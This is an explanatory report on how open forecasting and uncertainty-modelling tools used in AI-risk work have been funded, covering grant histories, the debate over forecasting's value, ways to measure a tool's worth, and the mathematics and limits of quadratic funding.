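# Crowd and Retroactive Funding for Open Forecasting Tools Used in AI Risk

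## Open forecasting and uncertainty-modelling tools, and who has paid for them

Forecasting tools are open platforms and software for making, collecting, scoring or modelling probabilities. People who study or manage the risks of advanced AI use them to make numerical estimates, such as how fast AI systems will improve or how much work a new safety rule would create. Most of the tools are free to use. They have been paid for mainly by a few philanthropic funders, some of which have since closed. Two proposed alternatives are crowd funding, in which many small contributors direct where the money goes, and retroactive funding, in which a funder pays for work after seeing the results.

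### What a user does with the tools

Metaculus is a forecasting website that launched in 2016. A visitor opens a question, such as what the best score on an AI benchmark will be by a certain date, and reads the rules, set in advance, for deciding the answer. The visitor enters a probability or, if the answer is a number, a spread of probabilities over the possible values. The site combines everyone's entries into one community forecast, which changes as people revise their entries, and scores each forecaster once the answer is known.

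Writing the rules for resolving a forecasting question is hard. Sylvain Chevalier of Metaculus gives the example "Will we achieve AGI by 2040?", where AGI means an AI that can do roughly anything a person can. People care about that question, but precise versions of it tend to be too narrow to be useful, and loose versions are impossible to forecast. One remedy Chevalier suggests is to combine many small, precise questions into an index.

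Funders have used Metaculus for their own planning. In 2019 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts on AI progress from the site, and *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto 2023) examines how accurate they were.

Fatebook is smaller and more personal. A user enters a prediction, such as that a company will delay its next model past March, with a probability and a date. On that date, Fatebook sends a reminder and the user records what happened. After a few dozen predictions, a chart shows the user's calibration, meaning whether the things they called 70% likely came true about 70% of the time.

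Guesstimate and Squiggle are tools for calculating with uncertain numbers. Guesstimate looks like a spreadsheet whose cells hold ranges, and Squiggle is a small programming language. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a nonprofit that Ozzie Gooen started in 2019, maintains both.

Suppose a regulator wants to know how many hours of expert time it will need each year to read incident reports from AI companies. An analyst is 90% sure that between 100 and 1,000 reports will arrive, and 90% sure that the average report will take between 2 and 8 hours. Multiplying the low ends gives 200 hours, and multiplying the high ends gives 8,000. That range is too wide, because reaching either end would require both quantities to be extreme in the same direction.

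The software can instead draw thousands of random pairs, one number from each range, multiply each pair and sort the results. In a lognormal distribution, the true value is as likely to be more than double the middle guess as less than half of it. If both quantities follow this distribution and are unrelated, the middle result is about 1,260 hours, and 90% of the results lie between about 330 and 4,850. The average is higher, about 1,770 hours, because a few very busy years raise it.

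### Why the users rarely pay

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else and its provider cannot easily exclude people who do not pay. A published probability fits this definition closely. Any number of people can read a 30% forecast without using it up, and any of them can repeat it to someone who has never visited the forecasting site. Open-source code also fits. Metaculus has made its code open source and promises a hoodie to outsiders who make a significant contribution.

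Free-riding means using a shared good while leaving others to pay for it, and people can do it without bad intentions. A research group might be willing to pay $5,000 a year rather than lose Squiggle. If someone else is already paying, the group can keep using Squiggle for free, and its $5,000 is better spent elsewhere. If every group reasons this way, the tool can go unfunded even though its users together value it at far more than it costs.

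Some services related to these tools do sell. Metaculus (2026) advertises tournaments on a customer's chosen topic, private instances (separate copies of the platform for one organisation's own questions), and access to professional forecasters. Each gives the customer something Metaculus can withhold from everyone else, such as confidentiality or skilled attention to the customer's own problem. QURI has also consulted for several organisations.

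The public part is much harder to charge for. Metaculus could put its questions behind a paywall, but volunteers make its forecasts, and a paywall would probably drive many of them away. No one can charge much for a programming language whose code is free to copy, either.

People have often asked Gooen why Guesstimate and Squiggle did not become a business. The market was small, and a company would probably have had to switch to something else to find a large one. Gooen also doubted that Squiggle offered enough to support a large company, especially as language models grew more powerful. QURI explained that the tools were for researchers in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible) and the neighbouring rationality community. Gooen suspected that pursuing enterprise deals would serve those researchers worse, and had little interest in doing so anyway.

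### The grants

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has been the largest funder of these tools. Its main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. It first paid the forecasting platform Metaculus in July 2019, under a $100,000 contract for forecasts about machine learning, according to *Metaculus — AI Forecasting Tournament*, published by Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures. Larger grants to develop the platform followed from 2022. Open Philanthropy lists five awards to Metaculus, worth $11.9 million in total.

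Open Philanthropy's aim, according to its *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)*, was to get more accurate forecasts in fields where it makes grants, such as AI and biosecurity, and so improve the decisions of people working there. Open Philanthropy was something like a customer, paying for forecasts it wanted, although everyone else could read them too.

Its money also went to the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods and how to apply them to policy. In February 2025 the institute received two grants totalling $10.08 million over three years. According to Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support*, the work includes estimating existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) and identifying early warning signals. This is mostly research, so counting the grants as money for tools would be misleading.

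The other regular funder is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises applications and recommends grants to donors, chiefly Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Few people decide where this money goes. In the 2025 round, twelve evaluators estimated how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant. Tallinn specified how far to defer to each evaluator, software converted the estimates into grant amounts, and Tallinn could then adjust them. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows that Metaculus received $750,000, of which $665,000 came from the recommendations of a single six-person panel.

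The table lists the main grants to organisations that build forecasting tools. Manifold is a play-money prediction market, and Sage Future is the nonprofit that built Fatebook.

| Year | Funder | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | QURI | $200,000 |
| 2022 | Open Philanthropy | Metaculus | $5,500,000 |
| 2022 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | QURI | $461,000 |
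| 2022 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Manifold | $343,000 |
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy | Metaculus | $3,000,000 |
| 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Manifold | $1,241,000 |
| 2024 | Open Philanthropy | Metaculus | $2,750,000 |
| 2024 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | QURI | $62,000 |
| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Metaculus | $750,000 |
| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Sage Future | $170,000 |
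| 2026 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Sage Future | $298,000 |

These grants total about $14.8 million, roughly three-quarters of it from Open Philanthropy. The two funders are less separate than they look, since Moskovitz gave $291,000 of the $298,000 for Sage Future in 2026 and Tallinn gave the other $7,000. Grant amounts also vary widely, which makes it hard to employ staff. For example, QURI's grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund went from $200,000 to $461,000 to $62,000.

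A third large funder, the FTX Future Fund, opened in February 2022 with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and ended that November when the exchange collapsed. Gooen recalls that it was interested in this kind of work "for a while".

### The Forecasting Fund closes

By 2025 Coefficient Giving had a Forecasting Fund that paid for platforms and practical tools, research on methods, tournaments, and projects to get forecasts into high-stakes decisions. In a newsletter of 19 December 2025, Coefficient Giving announced a request for proposals on using AI to improve forecasting and reasoning. It planned to give away $8–10 million, typically in grants of $100,000 to $1 million for projects lasting six months to two years. The work it wanted to fund included tools that help people build quantitative models. One of its examples of existing work was SquiggleAI, an app that uses a language model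 to write probabilistic estimates as code.

Applications to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* closed on 7 February 2026. Eighteen days later, the organisation announced in an update to the request that it was winding down the whole fund. It would still evaluate the proposals it had received, but it expected to fund fewer of them than planned. The update included neither a new total nor a reason. People disagree about whether forecasting deserves any charitable money, and one forum post is titled *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*.

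The fund has been inactive since 30 March 2026, but Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. The change matters most for general-purpose tools, because a fund for AI risk has good reason to pay for forecasts about AI but somewhat less reason to maintain a calculator that people also use for other things. Open Philanthropy had already funded forecasting through its AI-risk programme, according to its *Metaculus Forecasting Tournaments*, when it gave Metaculus $532,400 for tournaments comparing language models with human forecasters.

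The Long-Term Future Fund, another past supporter of QURI, is also closing. EA Funds, which ran it, is replacing it with a Transformative AI Fund that includes forecasting among its supporting fields and prefers early-stage projects.

Outsiders can't easily tell how Metaculus has fared since, because there appear to be no public figures for its revenue or for how much of its costs the paid services cover. It is a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose alongside profit. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list for 2026 does not include it so far. The site is still active, and its autumn 2026 tournament offers $5,000 in prizes, with another $2,500 if the community's forecast beats that of a guest forecaster, Kiko Llaneras.

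### QURI goes into maintenance mode

In June 2026, after about seven years of work, QURI (2026) announced that it would stop developing new software and doing new research. Guesstimate, Squiggle Hub (the website where people write and share Squiggle models) and RoastMyPost (another web app) will keep running. QURI will pay for hosting, apply security updates, and review outside contributions when it can. It is formally ending two older projects, Foretold and Metaforecast, which had not worked for some time.

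The organisation now has a couple of part-time contractors and no full-time employees. Gooen is president of the board. Committed funding will cover servers, software upkeep, and legal and bookkeeping costs for at least four years. Gooen expects those costs to fall and is "not worried about sustainability".

Lack of money was one of several reasons for the change. Gooen had an offer to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind and, after much deliberation, decided that was the more valuable use of time. Gooen had also become more concerned that powerful AI might arrive soon, and felt constrained by QURI's budget for computing power. The team had always been small, and for the last year it had been mainly Gooen.

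In the comments, a reader proposed taking over QURI and raising about $1 million over two years. Gooen replied that fundraising had been "definitely not trivial" even though QURI had mostly asked for much less than that, one year at a time, and that most funders in effective altruism now concentrate on areas such as technical AI safety and biological risk. More money would have eased the shortage of computing power, but it would not have removed the job offer or the worry about timing. QURI is therefore weak evidence that better funding keeps a tool's developers in place, and better evidence that a tool can outlast the team that built it, at least for a few years.

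### Three kinds of cost

Designing and writing new software is the largest expense for a platform like Metaculus, and the work continues after launch. When Metaculus wanted to add features and open-source its code, the original code was so old that the company rewrote the entire site. Grantmakers are fairly comfortable funding such projects because each has a plan, a budget and an end date. The 2025–26 request for proposals was for this kind of work.

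Maintaining a finished tool means keeping it usable, which requires servers, security fixes, bookkeeping and someone to respond when it breaks. Cost estimates depend heavily on what they include. QURI needs only part-time contractors because it has given up on major changes. Keeping even one full-time developer costs far more. OpenRefine, an open-source program for cleaning up messy data, estimates that a general-purpose developer costs $140,000–160,000 a year. Its *2026 Funding Update and Budget Direction* (2026) judged it increasingly unlikely that the available kinds of funding would support such a post, because funders favour clearly defined technical work with milestones, which routine repairs lack.

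Producing forecasts involves writing good questions, getting skilled people or machines to answer them, and judging the outcomes. This can cost as much as software. Open Philanthropy paid the forecasting company Hypermind $121,124 to collaborate with Metaculus on a single tournament about AI development. A panel of experts who will forecast AI's capabilities and economic effects costs $1,071,000 over two years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel*.

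This third cost is changing quickly. People who wanted a first-rate forecast on their own question usually hired a team of superforecasters, who have a record of exceptional accuracy. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that this took weeks and cost thousands of dollars, whereas AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. However, the title of BenWilson's (2026) September analysis, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, suggests that professionals were still slightly ahead in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament for bots.

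An AI forecaster is slower and more expensive to run than an ordinary chatbot because it does more research for each answer, but it should still make forecasts much cheaper to produce. It helps less in finding questions whose answers would change somebody's decision. Chevalier thinks this requires working closely with the people who want the answers.

A customer may pay for a forecast, and a grantmaker may pay for a new feature. Maintenance may cost the least of the three, but it has the fewest obvious buyers, and any scheme for sustaining these tools has to pay for it every year.

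Economists, programmers and philanthropists have proposed three kinds of mechanism for spreading such costs. Quadratic funding divides a sponsor's money among projects using a rule that favours projects with many donors over those with a few large ones. Retroactive funding pays for finished work according to how valuable judges think it is, sometimes through impact certificates, which are tradable claims to the credit for the work and any later reward. Assurance contracts collect pledges only if the total reaches a stated threshold.

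## What these tools are worth and whether anyone can measure it

All three mechanisms rely on people to judge what a tool is worth: donors in quadratic funding, judges in retroactive funding, and pledgers in an assurance contract. A forecasting tool's worth is hard to judge because most of its benefit depends on what other people then do or believe.

### Decisions, common knowledge and talent

A forecast improves a decision only by changing it. Suppose a foundation can spend $1 million preparing for a large AI-enabled cyberattack, and the preparation would prevent $10 million of damage if the attack came. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 10%. The staff think the chance is 5%, so they plan to do nothing. If a forecasting platform gives a more accurate estimate of 20%, the foundation prepares and gains $1 million on average (20% of $10 million, minus the $1 million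 cost). If the platform gives 7%, the foundation still does nothing, so the forecast has no value for this decision, however accurate it is.

Small gains in accuracy seldom matter. In a comment on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a staff member at Founders Pledge, a charity that has made many forecasting grants, said they knew of no important institution that would respond differently to forecasts of 63% and 65%. They thought the best reason to fund forecasting was the work that goes into it, such as choosing useful questions and finding out where colleagues disagree. James Newport, director of the forecasting group the Swift Centre, says the benefit comes when two people in a room discover that their forecasts are 40% apart (quoted in *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*, by the funding platform Manifund).

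Forecasts can also give a debate a shared reference point. Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, runs a yearly survey in which hundreds of people predict AI test scores and company revenues a year ahead. One aim is for everyone to see whether AI is moving faster than people expected, and to know that others can see it too. Revenue grew faster than respondents predicted, which counts against the common view that people overestimate AI's effects outside the laboratory.

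The survey's other aim is to find out who forecasts well. Forecasting sites can do this too, and some of their best users have gone on to prominent work on AI. Joel Becker, once the top trader on Manifold, joined the AI evaluation group METR and worked on its studies of how much AI speeds up programmers. Such people might have found the same jobs anyway. Lifland also worries that readers give too much weight to a good score on so few questions.

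Lifland explained in the comments on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* that the survey was not meant to produce numbers for important decisions. Setting up the 2026 edition took Lifland 18 hours and others perhaps 20 to 60 more. Lifland thought it was borderline whether running the survey was worth even that much time, because its effect was unclear.

### The case for ending the funding

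Marcus Abramovitch, who wrote the post under which these comments appeared, thinks charitable donors should stop funding forecasting. Some donors deliberately back long shots, hoping that one great success will make up for many failures. Abramovitch argues that donors who reason this way must also stop when the success does not come. The case has four premises:

- The effective altruism movement has spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, enough to expect results.
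- Nobody can point to decisions that are demonstrably better because of it.
- The money has gone to platforms and tools, when funders who really found forecasts useful would have bought answers.
- Funding continues because forecasting has become part of the movement's culture.

Abramovitch was Manifold's top-ranked forecaster for about a year, has made a five-figure profit on the prediction market Polymarket, and would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful. The two main replies came from people with an incentive to defend forecasting. Josh Rosenberg is chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which depends on grants of this kind, and he declares this conflict of interest at the start of *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*. The other reply, on the rationality forum LessWrong, came from an active Manifold user who had found the movement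 through forecasting.

The LessWrong author estimated that Coefficient Giving had spent about $50 million on forecasting over nearly a decade. Abramovitch was counting the whole movement, including both grants and investments in companies such as Manifold. Neither author gives a full breakdown, so it is unclear whether this difference in scope explains the whole gap between their figures.

Both authors also made mistakes. Abramovitch, working from the funder's spreadsheets, listed the Swift Centre as receiving millions, and promised a correction when its head objected. The LessWrong author calculated that $50 million over nearly a decade was $10 million a year, but it is closer to $5 million or $6 million. Spending was well above that average by 2025, when the Forecasting Fund gave $15.9 million, according to a commenter on Abramovitch's post.

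The total also depends on what counts as forecasting. Another commenter could reach $10 million a year for AI-related forecasting only by including groups such as METR, whose main work is testing AI systems. The main grants to organisations that build forecasting tools come to about $14.8 million. Much of the money in either total therefore probably went to other work.

**Has forecasting improved any decisions?** Rosenberg replied that the institute has informed AI companies' policies on what safeguards to apply as their models grow more capable, and has advised senior US national security officials. Most of the details are confidential, and Abramovitch offered to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see them. Rosenberg agreed with another critic that asserting influence is not enough, and said the institute had shown case studies to its funders.

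One public example began with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran in 2022. Experts and skilled forecasters estimated long-term risks to humanity, and they expected AI systems to reach top scores on most existing tests within a few years. The tournament also showed that progress on those tests would not settle the main disagreements about AI's impact. Coefficient Giving later invited proposals for better tests and cited the tournament in its announcement. Rosenberg says the institute was told that the forecasts had played a part. This is good evidence that forecasting research affected a grantmaker, though it doesn't show whether the new tests were worth the money.

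Rosenberg also points to citations in the *International AI Safety Report* and major newspapers, and thinks the institute should be compared with think tanks or the statistics website Our World in Data, whose benefits are also spread thinly over many readers. Abramovitch answered that this is no reason to prefer forecasting to anything else with diffuse benefits, and wanted the institute to estimate what each decision was worth and how much its work had changed the chance of that decision being made.

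Influence can also do harm. One critic noted that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI at only about 1%, called this "ludicrous", and suspected that the institute's advice had made company policies worse. Rosenberg replied that the advice was mostly about biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists largely agree.

Rosenberg's evidence offers little support for the platforms' value. It mostly concerns the institute's own research, and Rosenberg argues that ordinary forecasting sites rarely attract the experts policymakers rely on, or produce evidence that a government report can easily cite. The LessWrong author defends the platforms by comparing them to Wikipedia, which receives about $200 million a year from donations and its endowment, and whose value is clearly large though hard to measure. The author says tens of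 thousands of people get information from Metaculus and Manifold every day. The Wikipedia comparison shows that a benefit spread across many people can be large, but not that the platforms' benefit is.

A software vendor who has run forecasting projects for more than 150 companies, agencies and think tanks offers another explanation for the missing decisions. The vendor says clients who cancelled did so because too few employees took part or because managers ignored the results, sometimes to avoid admitting a mistake, and never because the forecasts were inaccurate. The vendor has an interest in blaming the customers, but if the account is right, neither a better tool nor a better way of funding it would have helped.

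The LessWrong author again uses Wikipedia as an example, arguing that paying teams of encyclopedia writers would have achieved less than paying for a site where anyone can write. Forecasting software spreads its cost over every question people ask on it, but this helps only if people also supply good answers. One commenter on Abramovitch's post had written many Metaculus questions because they wanted to know the answers, but usually learned little because so few people made forecasts.

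Funders had paid for some answers, such as those from Open Philanthropy's $1,071,000 expert panel on AI. Still, the head of the Swift Centre, which earns most of its income from organisations that want forecasts for their own decisions, agreed that too much had gone to platforms and research. The same person would keep funding core platforms such as Metaculus as a public good, but with hundreds of thousands of dollars, far less than the $2.75 million Open Philanthropy gave Metaculus in 2024. This suggests that someone can accept much of Abramovitch's argument and still want to pay for maintenance.

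Abramovitch compares forecasting to living in group houses, a habit of the movement that has little to do with doing good. The Founders Pledge staff member agreed that forecasting had more status than the evidence supported, but thought it too early to say whether the work had been useful. Coefficient Giving had already closed its Forecasting Fund but still makes forecasting grants through other funds. A commenter on Abramovitch's post expected those grants to face the same criteria as any other. A funder's motives do not determine whether a tool works, but they matter more if a crowd chooses what to fund, because people who enjoy forecasting may give to the tools they enjoy.

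The most damaging of the four premises is that forecasting has not been shown to influence decisions. Rosenberg's example shows that this is not true of all forecasting, but the lack of evidence remains a serious problem for general-purpose tools, which have few documented successes. One possible success is a Metaculus tournament meant to support decisions by Virginia's health department.

### Five ways to measure one tool

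A hypothetical free calculator estimates how much different safeguards would reduce the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks. It costs $60,000 a year to maintain and has 40 regular users. Thirty-five are students and hobbyists, and the other five work for a government agency that decides which AI models need extra testing.

**User counts** make the calculator look like a failure because they give the agency's analysts and the hobbyists the same weight. A developer paid per user could create fake accounts, or make the product more entertaining and less useful. The organiser of Manifund's essay prize, who helped create Manifold, has seen a tension between giving traders a satisfying game and giving the people who ask the questions useful information. Abramovitch estimates that prediction markets handle around $500 billion of trades a year, and complains that they mainly produce information such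 as the odds on basketball players' performances.

**Citations** would reveal some influential readers, but analysts rarely cite a calculator, especially in a confidential memo. They can more easily cite a published forecast than the software behind it, and startling forecasts attract more citations than dull ones. Groups in a small field can also cite each other. Rosenberg has said that the Forecasting Research Institute sets itself targets for prominent citations, which gives its staff a reason to seek publicity whether or not it helps anyone make decisions.

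Accuracy scores apply to a forecasting platform but not directly to the calculator, whose results depend on the numbers people enter. The usual score is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast for an event that happens scores (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

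A platform can improve its average score by asking easy questions. If it asks about events that each have a 1% chance, and its forecasters say 1%, the expected score is about 0.01. If it asks about events that are toss-ups, even perfect forecasters will score 0.25. Comparing forecasters on the same questions solves this problem, but it doesn't show whether the questions were worth asking.

Accuracy on long-term questions also takes a long time to measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored participants on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, about three years after the tournament. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall, so the scores gave little reason to prefer either group's views on longer-term risks. Metaculus got results much faster in its spring 2026 tournament,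 which scored 173 bots on 297 questions, but all of those questions resolved within months.

**Documented decisions** are closer to what funders want. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, a 2026 study of AI safety projects, asks whether a named outsider will take a costly, publicly recorded action that relies on a project's work. For Transluce, which makes tools for examining AI models, a leading AI company or government institute would have to document that it used those tools in an official evaluation. The hypothetical calculator would pass if the agency named it in a published decision, but private use by the analysts would not count. A developer could game the test by persuading a friendly official to cite the calculator in support of a decision already made.

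Even a perfect record of decisions would not show how much credit the calculator deserves for them. Suppose a correct choice by the agency is worth $5 million more than a wrong one. If the calculator raised the chance of a correct choice by 2 percentage points, it was worth $100,000, more than its annual cost. If it raised the chance by 0.2 points, it was worth $10,000. The analysts themselves probably could not tell which figure was closer.

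**Willingness to pay** avoids some of this guesswork by asking users to put up their own money. But however much the agency values the calculator, it can let others pay for it, and its rules may forbid it to pay. One commenter on Abramovitch's post pointed out that some officials would use forecasts but have no authority to fund them. Students may value the calculator but have no money to spend on it. Users surveyed about the tool's worth can safely exaggerate it if a foundation will pay, or understate it if they expect to be charged.

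Someone can also estimate a tool's value by going through its output by hand. Sempere (2021), in *An estimate of the value of Metaculus questions*, found that most questions did not directly influence decisions. A few were important, relevant to a decision and well suited to forecasters. Sempere very roughly estimated the questions' total value to the effective altruism community at $225,000 a year. This could be too high if nobody changed a decision or if $2,000 was too much for a highly valuable question. At that rate, Metaculus would take about 53 years to produce value equal to the $11.9 million it received from Open Philanthropy. Sempere also warned that the questions might account for only a fraction of the site's impact, so the estimate is a poor guide to the value of Metaculus as a whole and is more useful for choosing which questions to ask.

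### Payers who want a particular answer

Sponsoring a forecasting tool differs from sponsoring a bridge because the tool shapes what its users believe, and its funders may prefer some beliefs to others.

In *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, Sempere, who runs Sentinel, a group that watches for signs of large-scale catastrophes, warns that a payer could turn forecasting into something close to propaganda by asking leading questions, choosing sympathetic forecasters, and collecting probabilities from people who lose nothing by being wrong. The result could be misleading even if every forecaster were honest. For instance, a question about an "AI disaster" will get a much higher probability if the definition requires $1 million of damage rather than $1 billion, and a headline may omit that threshold.

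Funders already influence which topics are studied, often for good reasons. Coefficient Giving has funded tournaments on questions relevant to its other areas of work and commissioned research from the Forecasting Research Institute to guide its own grants. A funder that will act on the answer has a reason to want it to be right. But it also has existing programmes to defend, and the institute has a reason to please it.

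This pressure can work without anyone giving an order. In *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme*, Sempere (April 2026) prefaced some remarks about the funder with "I feel a bit more free to speak now". A grant connected to the newsletter was not going to be renewed. This is one writer's comment about criticising a funder, not evidence that anyone altered a forecast, but a forecaster who depends on the next grant could feel the same restraint.

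Retroactive funders see a forecast before deciding what it is worth. They can reward accuracy if the question has resolved, but on an unresolved question, such as whether humans will go extinct this century, they may reward agreement with their own views instead. The critic who called the superforecasters' 1% "ludicrous" was judging their work by whether he or she agreed with it. That critic may be right about the risk, but forecasters who expected such a judge to pay them would have a reason to give a higher number.

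Funders can limit the problem by settling the wording before they know the answers, choosing forecasters by their past accuracy, and promising to publish every result. Sempere also wants forecasters to have money at stake, and suggests adding $1 million to the trading pool for each of 100 Polymarket questions about AI. But betting works badly for the worst risks because, as a reader replied to Sempere, nobody can collect on a correct bet that AI will kill everyone.

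The danger also varies between tools. A funder of Metaculus could influence which questions appear on it. A funder of Squiggle has less control because users write their own models and enter their own numbers, but could still influence the examples that beginners copy. Spreading the cost over many donors would weaken any one donor's influence over either tool, unless most of them wanted the same conclusions.

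## Quadratic funding: the formula and its assumptions

Quadratic funding is meant for a sponsor who wants to pay for public goods but doesn't know which ones people value. Its formula, also known as liberal radicalism, turns people's donations into shares of the sponsor's matching pool. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and the economists Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl introduced it in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018).

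To find a project's total funding, F, take the square root of each donation, add the roots together, and square the sum:

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Here c₁ is the first donor's gift and n is the number of donors. The donations cover part of F, and the sponsor pays the rest as a match. If nine people give $1 each, the square roots add up to 9 and the project receives $81, of which the sponsor pays $72. If one person gives $9, the square root is 3, the project receives $9, and the sponsor pays nothing.

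*Pairwise coordination subsidies* (Buterin 2019) explains the match as a payment for each pair of donors who support the same project. If two people give $1 each, the sponsor adds $2. Nine such donors form 36 pairs, which gives the same $72. Doubling every gift only doubles the match, but doubling the number of donors roughly quadruples it.

### Why the formula uses square roots

A public good has the efficient amount of funding when one more dollar would produce one dollar of benefit, summed across everyone. Ordinary donations usually fall well short of that amount.

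Suppose nine research groups use a forecasting tool, and the yearly benefit to each group, in dollars, is 20 times the square root of the tool's funding. Funding of $100 is worth $200 to each group, and funding of $400 is worth $400, so each extra dollar helps less than the one before. A group that considers only its own benefit will stop giving when total funding reaches $100, because beyond that point another dollar brings it less than a dollar of benefit. That dollar would still be worth about $9 to the nine groups together, but none has a reason to give it.

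Quadratic funding raises the return on each group's gift. Write S for the sum of all the donors' square roots, so that F = S². The proof that this leads to the efficient amount has four steps:

1. If someone who has given c dollars gives slightly more, the project's funding rises by S/√c dollars for each extra dollar. (This is the derivative of S² with respect to c.)
2. The donor keeps giving until the benefit of another dollar given equals its cost. If V′ is what one more dollar of project funding is worth to this donor, then V′ × S/√c = 1.
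3. Rearranging gives V′ = √c/S. The donor's marginal value equals the square root of their own gift divided by the sum of everyone's square roots.
4. Those fractions add up to one across all the donors, so their marginal values do too. One more dollar for the project would produce exactly one dollar of total benefit.

In the example, each group gives $100. The square roots of their contributions add up to 90, so the tool receives $8,100, with $900 from the groups and $7,200 from the sponsor. The benefits total $16,200, which is $8,100 more than the cost. Under ordinary donations, the net gain would have been $1,700. Buterin and colleagues also considered powers other than the square; lower powers lead to too little funding and higher powers to too much.

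### What the proof assumes

The proof requires a sponsor with unlimited money. It also requires donors to be distinct people who act alone, care only about their own benefit, and know what the project is worth to them. Everyone who benefits must also take part.

The formula assumes that the sponsor has unlimited money. In the example, the sponsor pays eight-ninths of the cost, and with 100 equal donors it would pay 99%. In *Mechanisms to Fund Open Source*, Thomas therefore describes quadratic funding as a way to decide where money should go once someone has raised it. It could help a foundation choose between forecasting tools, but it would not replace a foundation that had stopped paying for them.

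Freitas (2023), in *Some thoughts on quadratic funding*, adds that the rule is a poor choice for a charity that mainly wants its match to attract more donations, because the donors' share of the total funding becomes tiny as their number grows.

Quadratic funding assumes that donors are selfish, but people who give to charity often care about others. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) proves that if even one donor gives some weight to another person's benefit, the rule pays out more than the efficient amount. The formula already adds up everyone's benefits, so when a donor gives for someone else's sake, it counts that person's benefit twice.

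The error can be large. Suppose each of the nine groups values a dollar of benefit to any other group at one-eighth of a dollar. With eight other groups, this doubles the value each group places on the tool. Each now gives $400, and the tool receives $32,400. The benefits also total $32,400, so even this modest goodwill eliminates the entire net gain.

**Donors who know what they gain.** Selfish groups that overestimated the tool's value by a factor of two would give the same $400 each, with the same result. If they underestimated it by half, the tool would receive $2,025 and the net gain would fall only to $6,075. Overestimates therefore do more damage here, and they are a real danger with forecasting tools, whose value even regular users find hard to judge.

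Donors also need to know roughly what others will give, since the effect of a gift depends on it. In Freitas's example, 1,000 people donate $1 each, which produces $1 million. If one of them gives $2 instead, the total rises by more than $800. Few people could work out their best gift under this rule, and most would probably give what seemed reasonable and hope for a good match.

Freitas and Maldonado (2022), in *Quadratic Funding with Incomplete Information*, studied donors who know their own preferences but are uncertain about other people's. They found that the rule is efficient only under "knife-edge conditions". The nine research groups happen to meet these conditions, because the square-root benefit makes $100 each group's best gift whatever the others give. With other benefit curves, a donor's best gift depends on what others give, so wrong guesses about those gifts lead to the wrong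 total.

The size of the loss depends on how quickly extra funding stops being useful. In one of their simulations, this happened quickly, and quadratic funding with nearly 200 people lost almost four times as much value as a planner who chose the amount that would be best on average without asking anyone. In other simulations, quadratic funding did much better than the planner. The result weakens the claim that quadratic funding is optimal, but it doesn't show that ordinary donations would be better.

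**Everyone who benefits takes part.** If only three of the nine groups hear about the round, the roots add up to 30 and the tool receives $900, a ninth of the efficient amount. This matters for forecasting because many people who gain from a better decision never see the forecast behind it.

Even if all these assumptions hold, "efficient" has a narrow meaning here. The theory measures a benefit by how much someone would pay for it, so students with little to spend have little influence, however much they need a tool. The objection in *A Mild Critique of Quadratic Funding* (2019) starts from this measure. Buterin and colleagues set aside the problem of unequal wealth by assuming that society has already distributed resources fairly in some other way.

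The model also assumes that people spend their own money on things they use, which expert grantmakers don't do. If ten experts recommend a tool, a foundation can be more confident that it is good, but Freitas sees no reason why their agreement should multiply the funding by exactly the amount in the formula. Freitas thinks a voting system would suit experts better.

### Dividing a fixed pool between two tools

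Sponsors have limited budgets, so organisers usually reduce every match by the same proportion. If the formula calls for $400,000 in matches and the pool holds $100,000, each project keeps its donations and gets a quarter of its calculated match.

In a hypothetical round, two tools compete for a $100,000 matching pool. Tool A forecasts cyberattacks, and 12 analysts give it $100 each. The square root of 100 is 10, so the roots add up to 120, and F is 120 squared, or $14,400. Subtracting the $1,200 in donations leaves a match of $13,200. Tool B is a popular prediction game, and 600 fans give it $1 each. Their roots add up to 600, so F is $360,000 and the match is $359,400. The two matches total $372,600, so the pool can pay only about 27% of each.

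| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Donors | 12 analysts | 600 fans |
| Total donations | $1,200 | $600 |
| Match before scaling | $13,200 | $359,400 |
| Payment from the pool | about $3,500 | about $96,500 |

Tool A raised twice as much from its donors as Tool B did but gets less than 4% of the pool. For A to get as much as B, each analyst would have to give about $2,700.

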